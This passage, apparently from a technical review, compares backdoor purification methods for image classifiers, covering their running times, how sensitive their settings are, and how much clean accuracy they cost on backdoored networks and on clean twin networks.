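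Comparing NFT with plain fine-tuning suggests that the masks mainly protect accuracy. Karim and colleagues tested both against nine attacks. For two of them, they report a higher accuracy after plain fine-tuning than before the repair, which looks like a mistake. Across the other seven, plain fine-tuning left an average ASR of 6.0% and an accuracy of 87.4%, while NFT left 1.9% and 90.4%. The augmentation alone could account for a difference in ASR of about this size. The extra 3 points of accuracy probably come from the masks, since NFT without augmentation was even more accurate.

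The masks could also help to remove the backdoor. Fine-tuning can change the incoming weights that matter for clean images without changing those that matter only for the trigger. A mask scales all of a neuron's incoming weights together, so when training on clean images turns a neuron down, its response to the trigger goes down too. This would explain why Wu and Wang could remove backdoors with masks learned without an adversarial search.

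This works only for neurons that clean images activate. A neuron that is inactive on every clean image gives its mask no gradient, and the regulariser keeps the mask at 1. NFT should therefore be poor at removing the kind of backdoor that Fine-Pruning was designed for, unless some of the mixed images activate the neuron. NFT's low ASR on BadNets suggests that such backdoors are uncommon in the networks that Karim and colleagues trained, but an attacker who controls the training could try to build one.

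## Running time and the choice of settings

Karim and colleagues say in the NFT paper that the leading defences either need a computationally heavy adversarial search or are too sensitive to their settings. If they are right, a method that skips the search should be quicker and easier to configure. The speed advantage looks real on small images, although less of it comes from skipping the search than the timings suggest. The evidence for easier configuration is weaker.

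### What the timings measure

Karim and colleagues timed six methods on CIFAR-10 with one NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card and averaged the results over 14 attacks. The table sets those times beside the number of passes over the clean set, where the paper lists it:

| Method | Seconds in total | Passes | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 118.1 | 500 | 0.24 |
| AWM | 112.5 | 100 | 1.13 |
| RNP | 102.6 | – | – |
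| FT-SAM | 98.7 | – | – |
| I-BAU | 92.5 | 10 | 9.25 |
| NFT | 28.4 | 100 | 0.28 |

NFT was 3.3 to 4.2 times as fast as the others. But FT-SAM and RNP, which don't search for a trigger, took about as long as the methods that do. FT-SAM computes the gradient twice for every update, and RNP has to damage the network and then learn its masks before pruning.

FT-SAM and RNP are arguably borderline cases, since both deliberately increase the clean loss at some point, but FIP has no such step and can be just as slow. In the FIP paper, Karim and colleagues report that tuning all the weights takes 91.7 seconds on the same kind of card, almost exactly I-BAU's time. The fast version, which tunes only the singular values, takes 20.8 seconds, plus 3.63 seconds to factor the weight matrices. Removing the smoothness penalty reduces the 20.8 seconds to 14.4, so the larger saving comes from tuning fewer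 parameters.

Running time also depends on the number of passes. ANP took about four times as long as NFT but made five times as many passes, so each pass was slightly quicker, even though it includes an inner search. Both methods learn one mask per neuron. AWM made as many passes as NFT and took four times as long, which is closer to what one would expect from a search, though AWM also learns a mask for each of the network's millions of weights. I-BAU had by far the slowest passes, partly because it used five times as many clean images, but it was still about 6.5 times slower than NFT per image. But I-BAU often needs only one update, so a defender could stop after the first pass, which took about nine seconds.

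The search probably makes each step slower in AWM and I-BAU, but the total time depends at least as much on how many steps the experimenters let each method run. A fairer test would time each method until it first reached a given ASR and accuracy. Min and colleagues did something close to this for fine-tuning methods by plotting the ASR after different numbers of passes. FST usually brought the ASR below 5% within a few passes.

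### Does a minute matter?

The difference in running time between defences hardly matters for a single CIFAR-10 network. Xu and colleagues used 15.1 GPU-hours to train 40 poisoned networks and run three defences on them, or about 23 minutes per network. Choosing NFT over ANP gives a one-time saving of a minute and a half per network. That would matter to a public repository that wanted to purify everything it hosts, because it would save about 250 GPU-hours over 10,000 such networks.

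Total running time also depends on how many settings the defender has to try. Karim and colleagues tested nine combinations of two NFT settings against one attack. At 28.4 seconds each, nine runs take over four minutes, twice as long as one run of ANP. ANP's pruning threshold is faster to vary, because the defender can learn the masks once and then try as many thresholds as they like, measuring accuracy each time.

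The running time of Neural Cleanse grows in proportion to the number of classes, while that of the searches in I-BAU, ANP and AWM does not. All methods, with or without a search, take longer on larger networks, and problems with more classes usually require more clean images.

Karim and colleagues' timings are for CIFAR-10, and their settings for larger datasets suggest that the ranking might not hold there. These are the numbers of passes:

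| Dataset | NFT | ANP | AWM | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 500 | 100 | 10 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| ImageNet | 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

On Tiny ImageNet, NFT made almost seven times as many passes as ANP. It made 200 passes over 5,000 clean images, processing a million images in total, compared with 50,000 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, NFT made about three times as many passes as ANP, although according to the paper two passes are enough. If the ratio of the two methods' times per pass was the same as on CIFAR-10, ANP was faster on both larger datasets.

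Other papers can't settle this because few of them report running times. Abad and colleagues found execution time in only about 5% of the 183 defence papers they reviewed. Their own experiments show why papers should report it. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each on average. Compatibility Clustering, PDB and AIBD did not finish within 10 hours. Several runs on ImageNet timed out even with a 24-hour limit, and some failed because they needed more than 300 GB of memory.

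These failures provide little evidence about trigger search, however. Compatibility Clustering filters the training data and PDB changes the training process, so AIBD is the only one of the three that works on an already trained network. Abad and colleagues attribute the failures to clustering and repeated gradient-based optimisation, which both scale badly with dataset size. Repeated optimisation includes long fine-tuning runs as well as trigger searches.

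Some defences run faster on an unpoisoned network and others run slower. A defender usually doesn't know which kind of network they have, so a useful report would give both times, measured on the same hardware.

### Settings chosen by watching the attack

Reported running times cover only the final run, not the time spent beforehand choosing a learning rate, threshold or size limit. In published experiments, researchers have often chosen these settings by looking at the attack success rate (ASR), which a real defender cannot measure without the trigger.

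Min and colleagues compared FST with a simplified version of FT-SAM, which limits the weight disturbance to a radius $\rho$. The original setting for CIFAR-10 was $\rho = 2$, but they found that this did not remove the backdoors in their experiments, so they raised it to 8. On GTSRB they raised it from 8 to 10. For ANP, they tried thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9 and presented results with a low ASR and acceptable accuracy, whereas Wu and Wang had used 0.2.

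This is legitimate, and it helped the competing methods. But a defender who ran FT-SAM with a radius of 2 would have seen good accuracy and had no reason to try a radius of 8.

NFT also requires choosing settings. Karim and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.05 on CIFAR-10, 0.01 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.001 on ImageNet. They also changed the number of passes and increased the clean set from 1% of the training data on CIFAR-10 to 3% on GTSRB and ImageNet and 5% on Tiny ImageNet. They say they chose the CIFAR-10 learning rate and batch size after observing the performance, which in those tests included the ASR.

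Abad and colleagues saw that the researchers whose code they reran had also found most of their settings by experiment, without a clear strategy for choosing them in a new situation.

### How sensitive are the search-free methods?

For NFT, Karim and colleagues varied $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the two numbers that set the lower limits on the masks. They used the LIRA attack, which had an ASR of 99.25% before the repair. Each cell gives the ASR, then the clean accuracy:

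| | $\beta=0.25$ | $\beta=0.50$ | $\beta=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=0.9$ | 3.65%, 88.52% | 3.42%, 88.34% | 4.87%, 89.12% |
| $\alpha=0.8$ | 2.73%, 89.97% | 1.53%, 90.57% | 3.76%, 89.34% |
| $\alpha=0.7$ | 4.18%, 87.64% | 4.92%, 87.78% | 5.23%, 88.10% |

For a defender, this is reassuring. Every combination removes most of the backdoor, and even the worst leaves an ASR of only 5.23%.

The grid of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ settings gives less support for NFT's lead over other methods. The published LIRA result comes from the setting with the lowest ASR and the highest accuracy in the grid. The setting with the median ASR has an ASR of 3.76% and an accuracy of 89.34%, compared with 3.86% and 89.22% for FT-SAM in the same paper. With a typical choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, NFT would have been roughly level with FT-SAM on this attack.

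A smaller $\alpha$ lets the masks fall further, which should give NFT more room to suppress the backdoor, yet the ASR in the grid was highest in the row with the smallest $\alpha$. A difference of two points between single runs may be chance. When Abad and colleagues repeated a BadNets experiment on CIFAR-100 ten times, the ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences, while accuracy was stable for most of them.

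Several other NFT settings seem to matter little. The ASR of the SIG attack stayed between 0.12% and 0.18% as the learning rate varied from 0.001 to 0.05, and between 0.10% and 0.23% as the batch size varied from 32 to 1,024. These are easy tests, since all six methods brought the ASR of SIG below 5%. A broader test varied the strength of the mask regulariser by a factor of 200. The average fall in ASR over the attacks stayed between 94.3 and 95.7 points, and the loss of accuracy stayed between 1.46 and 2.12 points.

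The choice of augmentation matters far more, since Cutout and AugMix left the Blended backdoor intact. Accuracy on that network was 92.68% with Cutout and 92.66% with AugMix, compared with 93.17% with MixUp. A defender who picked the most accurate version would have chosen MixUp, which was the right choice, and the same is true for BadNets and SIG. But a defender who tried only Cutout would have seen accuracy fall by only about 1.5 points and could have wrongly concluded that the repair had worked.

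Pruning methods have a similar problem with thresholds. CLP's cut-off, for example, has to be much higher for VGG-16 than for most other networks. Someone using CLP may not even have a clean set to check whether a cut-off has damaged the network.

### Default settings on a different network

Settings that work on one backdoored network can fail on a similar one. Xu and colleagues ran plain fine-tuning with the same settings on two groups of CIFAR-10 networks with BadNets backdoors. It lowered the ASR to 5% or less in all 11 networks in the first group. The second group had a slightly different architecture and a poisoning rate of 5% instead of 10%. There, fine-tuning lowered the ASR to 5% or less in only one of eight networks, and the average ASR was still 37%.

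Changing only how the backdoored networks were trained gave a similar result. Normally the learning rate falls towards zero by the end of training. When it did, fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD cleared the BadNets backdoor in all 33 runs. When the learning rate stayed constant, they cleared it in 15 of 33. A defender who downloads a network usually can't find out which schedule the attacker used.

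Methods with a search seem to have coped better with this change. BackdoorBench combines the ASR and the accuracy in one rating, in which 100 is a perfect repair and 50 means no effect. Xu and colleagues' ratings for BadNets were:

| Method | Search? | Falling learning rate | Constant learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | No | 96.3 | 85.9 |
| NAD | No | 95.8 | 88.8 |
| Fine-Pruning | No | 97.1 | 93.0 |
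| Neural Cleanse | Yes | 83.6 | 88.4 |
| ANP | Yes | 94.3 | 95.4 |
| I-BAU | Yes | 94.8 | 97.1 |
| SAU | Yes | 96.4 | 97.8 |

The search-free methods all got worse, while the searching methods all got better. Part of the improvement probably comes from smaller losses of accuracy, so the fall in the first three rows is more informative. ANP's ratings are also too favourable, because the benchmark chose ANP's threshold using the ASR. The result is also specific to BadNets, since fine-tuning ranked first or second on WaNet under both schedules. Still, this is some of the best evidence available on how the two groups behave at fixed settings, and it favours the searching methods.

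Abad and colleagues ran each defence with the default settings in its official code on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They measured how much the remaining attack success rate (ASR) varied across the datasets, using the average distance from the mean. For example, if a defence leaves ASRs of 5%, 20% and 80%, the mean is 35%, the distances from it are 30, 15 and 45 points, and the spread is their average, 30 points. Abad and colleagues averaged this spread over all their experiments and found that it was large for most defences.

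Only three defences had spreads near zero, and I-BAU was the only one that purifies a trained network. But its accuracy on ImageNet was close to zero, which usually keeps the ASR low too. A defence that left every backdoor fully working would also have a spread of zero. The spread can therefore show that default settings fail to carry over, but not that they succeed.

Abad and colleagues acknowledge that using default settings probably made several defences look worse than they are. This limits their results as a measure of what each method can do, but it matters less for estimating how well the methods would work for a defender who doesn't know the attack success rate.

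### Getting the method to work at all

A trigger search has more parts that can go wrong. Xu and colleagues describe two mistakes in their first implementation of Neural Cleanse. It searched for a trigger in images with rescaled pixel values and limited the pattern to values of at most 1.0, but the white of the BadNets patch is 2.06 on that scale. The search could not reproduce the colour, so it used a larger stencil, which made the target class look less unusual. They had also kept the weight $\lambda$ constant, although Neural Cleanse is supposed to adjust it as it runs.

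After the corrections, the method detected the backdoor in 14 of 14 networks instead of 9, and mean ASR after repair fell from 36.8% to 0.8%. Their first version of ANP also had several errors, including a weight on the wrong one of its two losses. Plain fine-tuning gives an inexperienced user fewer chances to make such mistakes, which may be the best practical argument for search-free methods.

A comparison is also only as reliable as its versions of the competing methods. The NFT and FIP papers test ANP and I-BAU on the same 14 CIFAR-10 attacks, with the same starting ASRs, but their results differ, sometimes by a lot. After I-BAU, one feature-space attack has an ASR of 66.70% in the NFT paper and 16.70% in the FIP paper.

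But the differences don't look like the effect of new settings. For both methods and all 14 attacks, the two ASRs differ by a whole number of points or not at all. ANP's ASR on BadNets, for example, is 4.87% in one paper and 6.87% in the other, and on WaNet it is 5.81% and 9.81%. Separate runs would practically never give the same two digits after the decimal point in every case. Without an explanation, these tables can't show how sensitive ANP and I-BAU are to their settings, and they are a reason for caution about the size of NFT's lead over them.

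### Choosing settings without the ASR

A defender can still measure clean accuracy, so the obvious rule is to set a maximum drop, such as 4 points, and make the largest change to the network that stays within it. Fine-Pruning uses this rule, and D3 has a built-in version that limits the clean loss instead of the drop in accuracy.

The second half of the rule is essential. An untouched network passes any accuracy floor, and its backdoor works perfectly.

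Xu and colleagues tested ANP with such a rule. BackdoorBench's version of ANP tries a range of thresholds and keeps the one with the lowest ASR, provided accuracy stays within 10% of its original value. For a network with 94% accuracy, this allows accuracy to fall by up to 9.4 points. Xu and colleagues instead used a rule that a defender could follow, which was to choose the highest threshold, and so prune the most, within the same accuracy limit.

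On the poisoned networks, the change made little difference. The two rules picked the same threshold in 97 of 110 runs, and for each of nine attacks they cleared the backdoor equally often. The clean twins, which have no backdoor to remove, fared much worse. These are the points of accuracy that the twins lost:

| Training recipe | Threshold chosen by ASR | Threshold chosen by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
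| BadNets | 2.49 | 6.44 |
| WaNet | 1.78 | 6.79 |

Xu and colleagues had predicted in writing that the two BadNets figures would be within a point of each other. On the clean twins, the two rules chose the same threshold in 35 of 110 runs. The threshold with the lowest ASR is more or less arbitrary on a clean twin, and pruning at that threshold often removes very few neurons. The rule based on accuracy prunes until it reaches the limit, even when there is no backdoor to remove. Across the nine attacks, the twins lost between 1.43 and 7.27 points under the ASR rule and between 5.20 and 7.27 under the accuracy rule.

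Looking at the ASR mainly protected the networks that had no backdoor, and ANP did not need it to remove the backdoors from the others. Published figures for how much ANP harms clean networks are probably too low if researchers chose the threshold by looking at the ASR. The same could be true of other methods with a setting tuned by ASR, though Xu and colleagues tested this only for ANP.

A stricter floor would protect clean networks better, but it can leave the backdoor in place. In separate experiments, Xu and colleagues allowed ANP to lose only 2 points of accuracy. ANP cleared the backdoor in 3 of 14 networks, and the mean ASR was still 51%. Plain fine-tuning also worked poorly on these networks, so 2 points may be enough for others. The basic weakness of an accuracy floor is that the right limit depends on the network, and accuracy shows only how much damage the repair has done.

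A small clean set also makes the accuracy floor hard to apply. A 2-point fall in accuracy on 500 images amounts to only ten images, and if the set has just ten images, a single mistake lowers accuracy by 10 points. If the defender also trains on these images, the network may classify them correctly even when its accuracy on new images has fallen. The defender therefore has to set some aside for measurement, which leaves fewer for the repair.

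A defender can also choose settings by reconstructing a trigger and measuring how often it still works after the repair. This can be badly misleading, because the real trigger may still work when the reconstructed one mostly fails, as in the Trojan Square example. It would probably be safer to use the reconstructed trigger only to rule settings out, since the repair has not gone far enough if that trigger still works.

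A defender could also choose the settings by planting a backdoor with a known trigger in a similar network and finding which settings remove it. This would work for either kind of method, but it requires an extra training run, which on CIFAR-10 would take far longer than the purification. The tests with different learning-rate schedules also suggest that the second network would have to resemble the attacker's quite closely, including in training details the defender may never learn.

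## What purification costs in accuracy

Papers usually report the accuracy lost to purification as the drop in clean accuracy, meaning the backdoored network's clean accuracy before the repair minus its clean accuracy afterwards. Besides the effect of removing the backdoor, this drop depends on how well the attacker trained the network, and it includes any harm the method would do to a network with no backdoor. That harm matters a great deal to a defender who purifies every network they download, since most of those networks presumably have no backdoor.

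### A clean twin for comparison

Xu and colleagues run each defence twice, once on a backdoored network and once on its clean twin. Write $Q(\theta)$ for the clean accuracy of network $\theta$, and $D\theta$ for the network after defence $D$. Then

$$\underbrace{Q(\theta_{\text{pois}})-Q(D\theta_{\text{pois}})}_{\text{reported cost}}=\underbrace{Q(\theta_{\text{twin}})-Q(D\theta_{\text{twin}})}_{\text{twin's loss}}+\text{remainder}$$

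They call the twin's accuracy loss the tare, after the weight of the empty container that a scale subtracts. The training data for most twins included a few poisoned images, but these made little difference. When they trained some twins without poisoned images, the average losses changed by at most 0.35 points.

They trained eleven pairs of CIFAR-10 networks with the BadNets attack at a 10% poisoning rate and gave each defence a 5% clean set. These are the average losses in percentage points, where a minus sign means that accuracy rose:

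| Method | Search? | Reported cost | Twin's loss | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | No | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| NAD | No | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Fine-Pruning | No | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| Neural Cleanse | Yes | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| ANP | Yes | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| SAU | Yes | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | Yes | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |

Fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of the backdoored networks from about 91.6% to 90.6%, and that of their clean twins only from 93.7% to 93.6%, so about an eighth of the reported loss also occurs without a backdoor. With I-BAU and SAU, the twins lost more accuracy than the backdoored networks did. SAU's reported loss is 1.39 points, but the twins lost almost twice that. Fine-Pruning caused no apparent loss in the backdoored networks but lowered the twins' accuracy by about a point.

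The remainder doesn't measure the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor either, because the backdoored networks started 2.06 points below their twins and so had less accuracy to lose. If a defence brings every network to about the same accuracy, the remainder is negative even when removing the backdoor doesn't reduce accuracy. When only the accuracies after the repair are compared, the backdoored networks are below their twins by 2.94 points after fine-tuning, 0.76 after SAU and 0.21 after I-BAU.

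To estimate how much a low starting accuracy matters, Xu and colleagues made unpoisoned networks less accurate by training some with a few wrong labels and others with fewer images. When the results are extrapolated to a gap of 2.06 points, the low start alone would produce a remainder of −1.14 in the networks with wrong labels and +0.41 in those with fewer images. Depending on which correction is applied, removing the backdoor accounts for between −3% and 64% of the average reported accuracy loss. Xu and colleagues sensibly apply neither. The twin's accuracy loss is the more reliable figure, because it comes from a network with no backdoor to remove and needs no correction.

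### Does searching cost more?

The three search-free methods in the table lowered the clean twins' accuracy by 0.13 to 1.05 points, while the four searching methods lowered it by 1.31 to 5.70 points. When Xu and colleagues averaged over the training recipes of seven attacks, the same three methods again lowered accuracy the least.

One comparison suggests that the search itself causes part of this accuracy loss. On well-trained twins from the WaNet recipe, SAU lowered accuracy by 2.88 points. Fifty passes of plain fine-tuning at SAU's low learning rate lowered the accuracy of such twins by only 0.45 points. Xu and colleagues attribute SAU's loss to its training against adversarial images. This seems right, because the learning rate explains little of the loss.

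Fine-tuning, NAD and Fine-Pruning lose little accuracy partly because they change the network only slightly, and against four other attacks they removed the backdoor in only 1 of 69 runs. Search-free methods that change the network more don't reliably preserve accuracy. CLP lowered the clean twins' accuracy more than Neural Cleanse did on average. RNP lowered it more than I-BAU did, and by more than 20 points in 10 of 50 twins.

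Xu and colleagues did not test NFT, FIP, FST or D3. Karim and colleagues found a small average loss in accuracy for NFT, but they measured it on backdoored networks, so it doesn't show how NFT affects the accuracy of a clean one.

### Undertrained networks

In BackdoorBench, repair regularly appears to improve the network for three of the sixteen attacks. Xu and colleagues traced the cause to a few lines in the configuration files.

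BackdoorBench normally trains a network for 100 passes and lowers the learning rate gradually towards zero. A high rate early on helps the network learn quickly, and a low rate at the end lets it settle. For WaNet, Input-Aware and BPP (an attack whose trigger is a coarser set of colours), the benchmark uses the schedule from the attacks' original code, which cuts the rate sharply after 100, 200, 300 and 400 passes. The original code trained for 600 to 1,000 passes, but BackdoorBench stops at 100, so training ends before the rate has fallen.

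To test whether this explains the apparent gains, Xu and colleagues swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets and changed nothing else. With its usual constant learning rate, the WaNet twin was 91.50% accurate, and fine-tuning raised this by 1.99 points. With a falling rate, the twin started at 94.18% and fine-tuning lowered it by 0.51. The BadNets twins showed the same effect in reverse. These are their average losses in points:

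| Method | Falling learning rate | Constant learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.13 | −2.29 |
| NAD | 0.33 | −2.00 |
| Fine-Pruning | 1.05 | −1.95 |
| ANP | 2.49 | 1.57 |
| SAU | 2.70 | −0.58 |
| I-BAU | 5.70 | 0.26 |

None of these networks had a backdoor. Across both attacks, there were 132 combinations of a training run with fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning or NAD. In 131 of them, accuracy rose if the learning rate had been constant and fell if it had not.

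Fine-tuning brings all these networks to nearly the same accuracy. The four kinds of twin ranged from 91.09% to 94.18% before fine-tuning, and afterwards they were all within about 0.3 points of each other, near 93.5%. The reported accuracy loss is therefore roughly the starting accuracy minus 93.5%, which is negative for any network that starts lower. SAU also brings networks to a common accuracy, but near 91.4%. The undertrained networks start at about that level, so SAU looks as if it loses almost no accuracy on them. I-BAU does not bring networks to a common accuracy.

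Finishing the training that the attacker cut short seems to explain only a small part of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning. The WaNet twin gained about 2.0 points over 100 passes of fine-tuning, and 1.5 of those came in the first five, before the learning rate had fallen noticeably. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the gain to fine-tuning's own settings, which include a batch size twice as large as the attacker's.

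The effect varied in size but had the same direction on CIFAR-100, on a different architecture (VGG19-BN), and in a second toolkit when Xu and colleagues shortened that toolkit's training in the same way. On CIFAR-100, the change of schedule moved the WaNet twin by 6 points. On VGG19-BN, though, fine-tuning did not bring the networks to the same level, and the originally undertrained twins ended 1.3 points ahead.

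A network can also have low accuracy before repair because the poison damaged it. At a 10% poisoning rate, networks attacked with SIG were only 84.58% accurate, even though their learning rate had fallen normally, while their twins were 93.83% accurate. Fine-tuning raised the attacked networks' accuracy by 6.16 points but still left them 3 points less accurate than their repaired twins.

A defender who receives an undertrained network benefits from fine-tuning it, but some papers have wrongly treated this gain as evidence that removing backdoors doesn't reduce accuracy. Lin and colleagues' TSBD, for instance, slightly raised average accuracy over eight attacks, but the average gain becomes a loss when the two attacks with undertrained networks are excluded. When Xu and colleagues reran TSBD on WaNet, it raised the accuracy of backdoored networks by 2.90 points with the constant learning rate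 but gave no measurable gain with the falling one. Matching unpoisoned networks gained 1.11 points with the constant rate and lost 2.59 with the falling one.

Rankings of defences by accuracy drop are mostly reliable within a single attack, because every defence starts from the same network. Accuracy drops can be misleading when someone reads one on its own, averages them over several attacks, or compares one method's drop on WaNet with another's on BadNets.

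### A rating that counts gains as zero

The formula for BackdoorBench's rating, the defence effectiveness rating, hides these gains:

$$\text{DER}=\tfrac12\big[\max(0,\Delta A)-\max(0,\Delta Q)+1\big]$$

Here $\Delta A$ is the fall in attack success rate (ASR) and $\Delta Q$ the fall in clean accuracy, both as fractions. A repair that lowers the ASR from 98% to 1% and accuracy from 92% to 90% scores $\tfrac12(0.97-0.02+1)=0.975$, or 97.5 out of 100.

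The second $\max$ counts any rise in accuracy as no change. If the same repair had raised accuracy by 3 points, it would still score 98.5, so a reader who sees only the rating cannot tell that the network improved. Xu and colleagues computed the rating for five defences from the accuracies on BackdoorBench's public leaderboard. The cut-off applied in 13 of the 15 results for the three attacks with undertrained networks, and in none of the 25 results for five attacks that start from fully trained networks.

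Removing the cut-off would create a worse problem, because a gain in accuracy would then raise the rating. Fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD raised the accuracy of networks backdoored with WaNet by an average of 3.07 points, which would add about 1.5 points to their ratings even though the gain is unrelated to the backdoor.

Xu and colleagues suggest measuring the drop in accuracy from a clean, fully trained network instead. The same three methods then lose 0.59 points on WaNet with the constant learning rate and 0.77 with the falling one, so the schedule hardly matters. On BadNets they lose 3.03 points, compared with 0.96 by the usual measure. The new measure is closer to what a user wants to know, which is how much worse the repaired network is than a good one. However, it also attributes the poison's damage to the defence, so the twin's loss still has to be reported alongside it.

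The rating also gives accuracy little weight. ANP's reported loss of 6.50 accuracy points on BadNets would rule it out for many uses, but lowers its score by only 3.25.

### When most networks have no backdoor

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the networks that a defender repairs are backdoored. The average cost per network is

$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{twin}}+p\,c_{\text{rep}}$$

where $c_{\text{twin}}$ is the twin's loss and $c_{\text{rep}}$ the reported cost. Published tables give the value at $p=1$, which is right only for a defender who already knows that the network is backdoored.

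At $p=0.05$, with the BadNets figures, fine-tuning lowers accuracy by $0.95\times0.13+0.05\times1.01$, or about 0.17 points per network. The loss is 0.42 points for NAD, 0.99 for Fine-Pruning, 1.32 for Neural Cleanse, 2.63 for SAU, 2.69 for ANP and 5.61 for I-BAU. ANP's loss would be roughly 6.4 points if its threshold were chosen by accuracy alone.

The order of the methods can change with $p$. SAU has a lower reported cost than NAD, 1.39 points against 2.10, but the twins lose 2.70 with SAU and only 0.33 with NAD. The two methods cost the same when

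$$p=\frac{2.70-0.33}{(2.70-0.33)+(2.10-1.39)}\approx0.77$$

so NAD is the cheaper choice unless more than about three quarters of the networks are backdoored. On BadNets, Xu and colleagues found four pairs of methods that change places like this, and all four are in the clean-network order when $p$ is below 0.24. They found no reliable reversal on WaNet or Blended, so the published order may be good enough there.

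The formula includes only accuracy, but a defender also has to weigh the harm of leaving a backdoor in place. The defender can roughly express the harm of a working backdoor as $H$ points of accuracy. If the repair always succeeds, it is worthwhile when $pH$ exceeds the average loss of accuracy. At $p=0.05$, $H$ must be above 3.5 for fine-tuning, 26 for Neural Cleanse and 112 for I-BAU. To justify I-BAU, the defender would therefore have to consider a backdoor worse than a network that gets every answer wrong. That may be true for some security systems, but for most uses it would be hard to justify running I-BAU on every downloaded network.

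Neural Cleanse can avoid much of this accuracy loss by repairing only the networks that its detector flags. Xu and colleagues tested this on a separate set of 14 pairs of networks, each made up of a backdoored network and its clean twin. The detector flagged all 14 backdoored networks, and repairing them lowered accuracy by 0.78 points on average. It did not flag 10 of the clean twins, but it wrongly flagged the other four, which each lost about 3 points or more when repaired. When every clean twin was repaired regardless of the detector's result, the average loss was 3.40 points.

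The repair lowers accuracy much more in a clean network than in a backdoored one because a clean network has no trigger to find. The search instead returns a large, diffuse pattern, and training against that pattern damages the network. In a backdoored network, the search recovers a small, real trigger, which the network can learn to ignore without much harm.

With a false alarm rate of 4 in 14, clean networks lose an average of $(4/14)\times3.40$, or about 0.97 points. At $p=0.05$, the detector reduces the average loss over all networks by 2.3 points, from about 3.27 to 0.96.

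It did less well in BackdoorBench's own version, where it raised false alarms on 16 of 50 clean twins across seven attack recipes and missed 3 of 11 backdoored BadNets networks. A missed network keeps its backdoor but loses no accuracy, so the average accuracy loss doesn't reflect these misses.

The benefit of a detector depends on the repair that follows it. At $p=0.05$, even a perfect detector would save only 0.12 points of accuracy per network if the repair were plain fine-tuning, but 5.4 points if it were I-BAU. The smaller saving hardly seems to justify the risk of missing a backdoor. One of the main arguments for reconstructing the trigger is that it can show whether a network is backdoored, but part of the value of knowing this comes from avoiding repairs that greatly reduce accuracy. A defender with an effective repair that barely reduces accuracy can apply it to every network.

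### Losses in single classes

An average over all test images can hide a large loss in one class. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, measure the loss for each class $c$ separately:

$$D_c=\max\big(0,\;A_c(\text{before})-A_c(\text{after})\big)$$

where $A_c$ is the clean accuracy on that class. If the test set has $C$ classes of equal size and one of them loses $\delta$ points while the others stay the same, overall accuracy falls by only $\delta/C$. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so a network could stop recognising one of them entirely and lose less than a point overall. Gains in other classes can hide even that. If one class loses 30 points and another gains 30, overall accuracy does not change.

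Purification can sharply reduce accuracy in one class while changing overall accuracy little, whether or not the method searches. On CIFAR-100, ANP, which searches, reduced overall accuracy by 1.91 points and accuracy in one class by 52 points. The loss in that class accounts for only 0.52 of the 1.91 points. D3, which does not search, was close to perfect by the usual measures, reducing the attack success rate of an Input-Aware backdoor to 0.05% and raising overall accuracy by 0.72 points. However, the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points in each of three repetitions.

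Chance alone would cause some loss in the worst class. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class. Suppose a repair changed whether the network was right on 20 of them at random, with gains and losses equally likely. A class's accuracy would then typically move by about 4.5 points, and the worst-hit of 100 classes would lose around 11. Song and colleagues report losses well beyond that. But they compare each network only with itself before the repair, so we can't tell whether a clean twin would have lost as much in its worst class. D3's overall gain needs the same caution, because Input-Aware is one of the attacks that BackdoorBench undertrains, and improvements in other classes may come from extra training.

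Many repairs make the network less likely to choose the target class, which can lower accuracy on that class. Yang and colleagues' LMR ends with a fine-tuning stage specifically to restore it. Song and colleagues found losses in other classes too, and no fixed group of classes was always affected. A defender therefore has to check every class, which takes a lot of clean data. A 5% clean set from CIFAR-100 has 25 images per class, so a 24-point loss in one class would appear as six extra mistakes, and only if the defender had kept those images out of the repair. A 1% set has five images per class, too few to detect anything less than a collapse in accuracy.

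For some uses, a large loss of accuracy on one class matters more than the drop in overall accuracy. A traffic-sign classifier that is slightly worse on every sign may still be usable, but one that misses half of all stop signs is not, even if its average accuracy is higher.

### Where the triggered images go

Clean accuracy also doesn't count mistakes on triggered images. Karim and colleagues plotted a backdoored network's internal features and found that the triggered images form their own cluster near the target class. They want purification to break up this cluster so that the network assigns each image to its true class.

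Against BadNets, NFT returns 86.82% of triggered images to their true class and leaves 1.74% in the target class, so about 11% go to some other wrong class. Against SIG, it corrects 55.18%, so the network still misclassifies about 45% of images with the stripe trigger, although the attack success rate (ASR) is only 0.12%.

The clean twins provide some evidence that the stripes themselves cause part of this. Xu and colleagues found that four of five SIG twins exceeded their 5% limit on attack success rate, and one assigned 21.3% of striped images to the target class. They think this happens because the stripes shift any network's predictions, not because of the ten poisoned images in the twin's training set.

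If they are right, an ASR of 0.12% is lower than many unpoisoned networks would have. NFT may then have done more than undo the backdoor, by making the network less likely than an ordinary one to assign striped images to the target class. If so, NFT moved some images out of the target class that an ordinary network would also have put there, and moving them to another wrong class did not help the user. This is only a possibility, because the two groups trained their networks differently and may have used stripes of different strengths.

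## Purification with very few clean examples

Most of the results so far come from clean sets of 500 to 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. With only ten images, one per class, several methods can still remove most of a backdoor, but the repaired network typically loses 9 to 20 points of accuracy. The defender may also have images that differ from those the network was trained on, or no images at all.

### How each approach runs short of data

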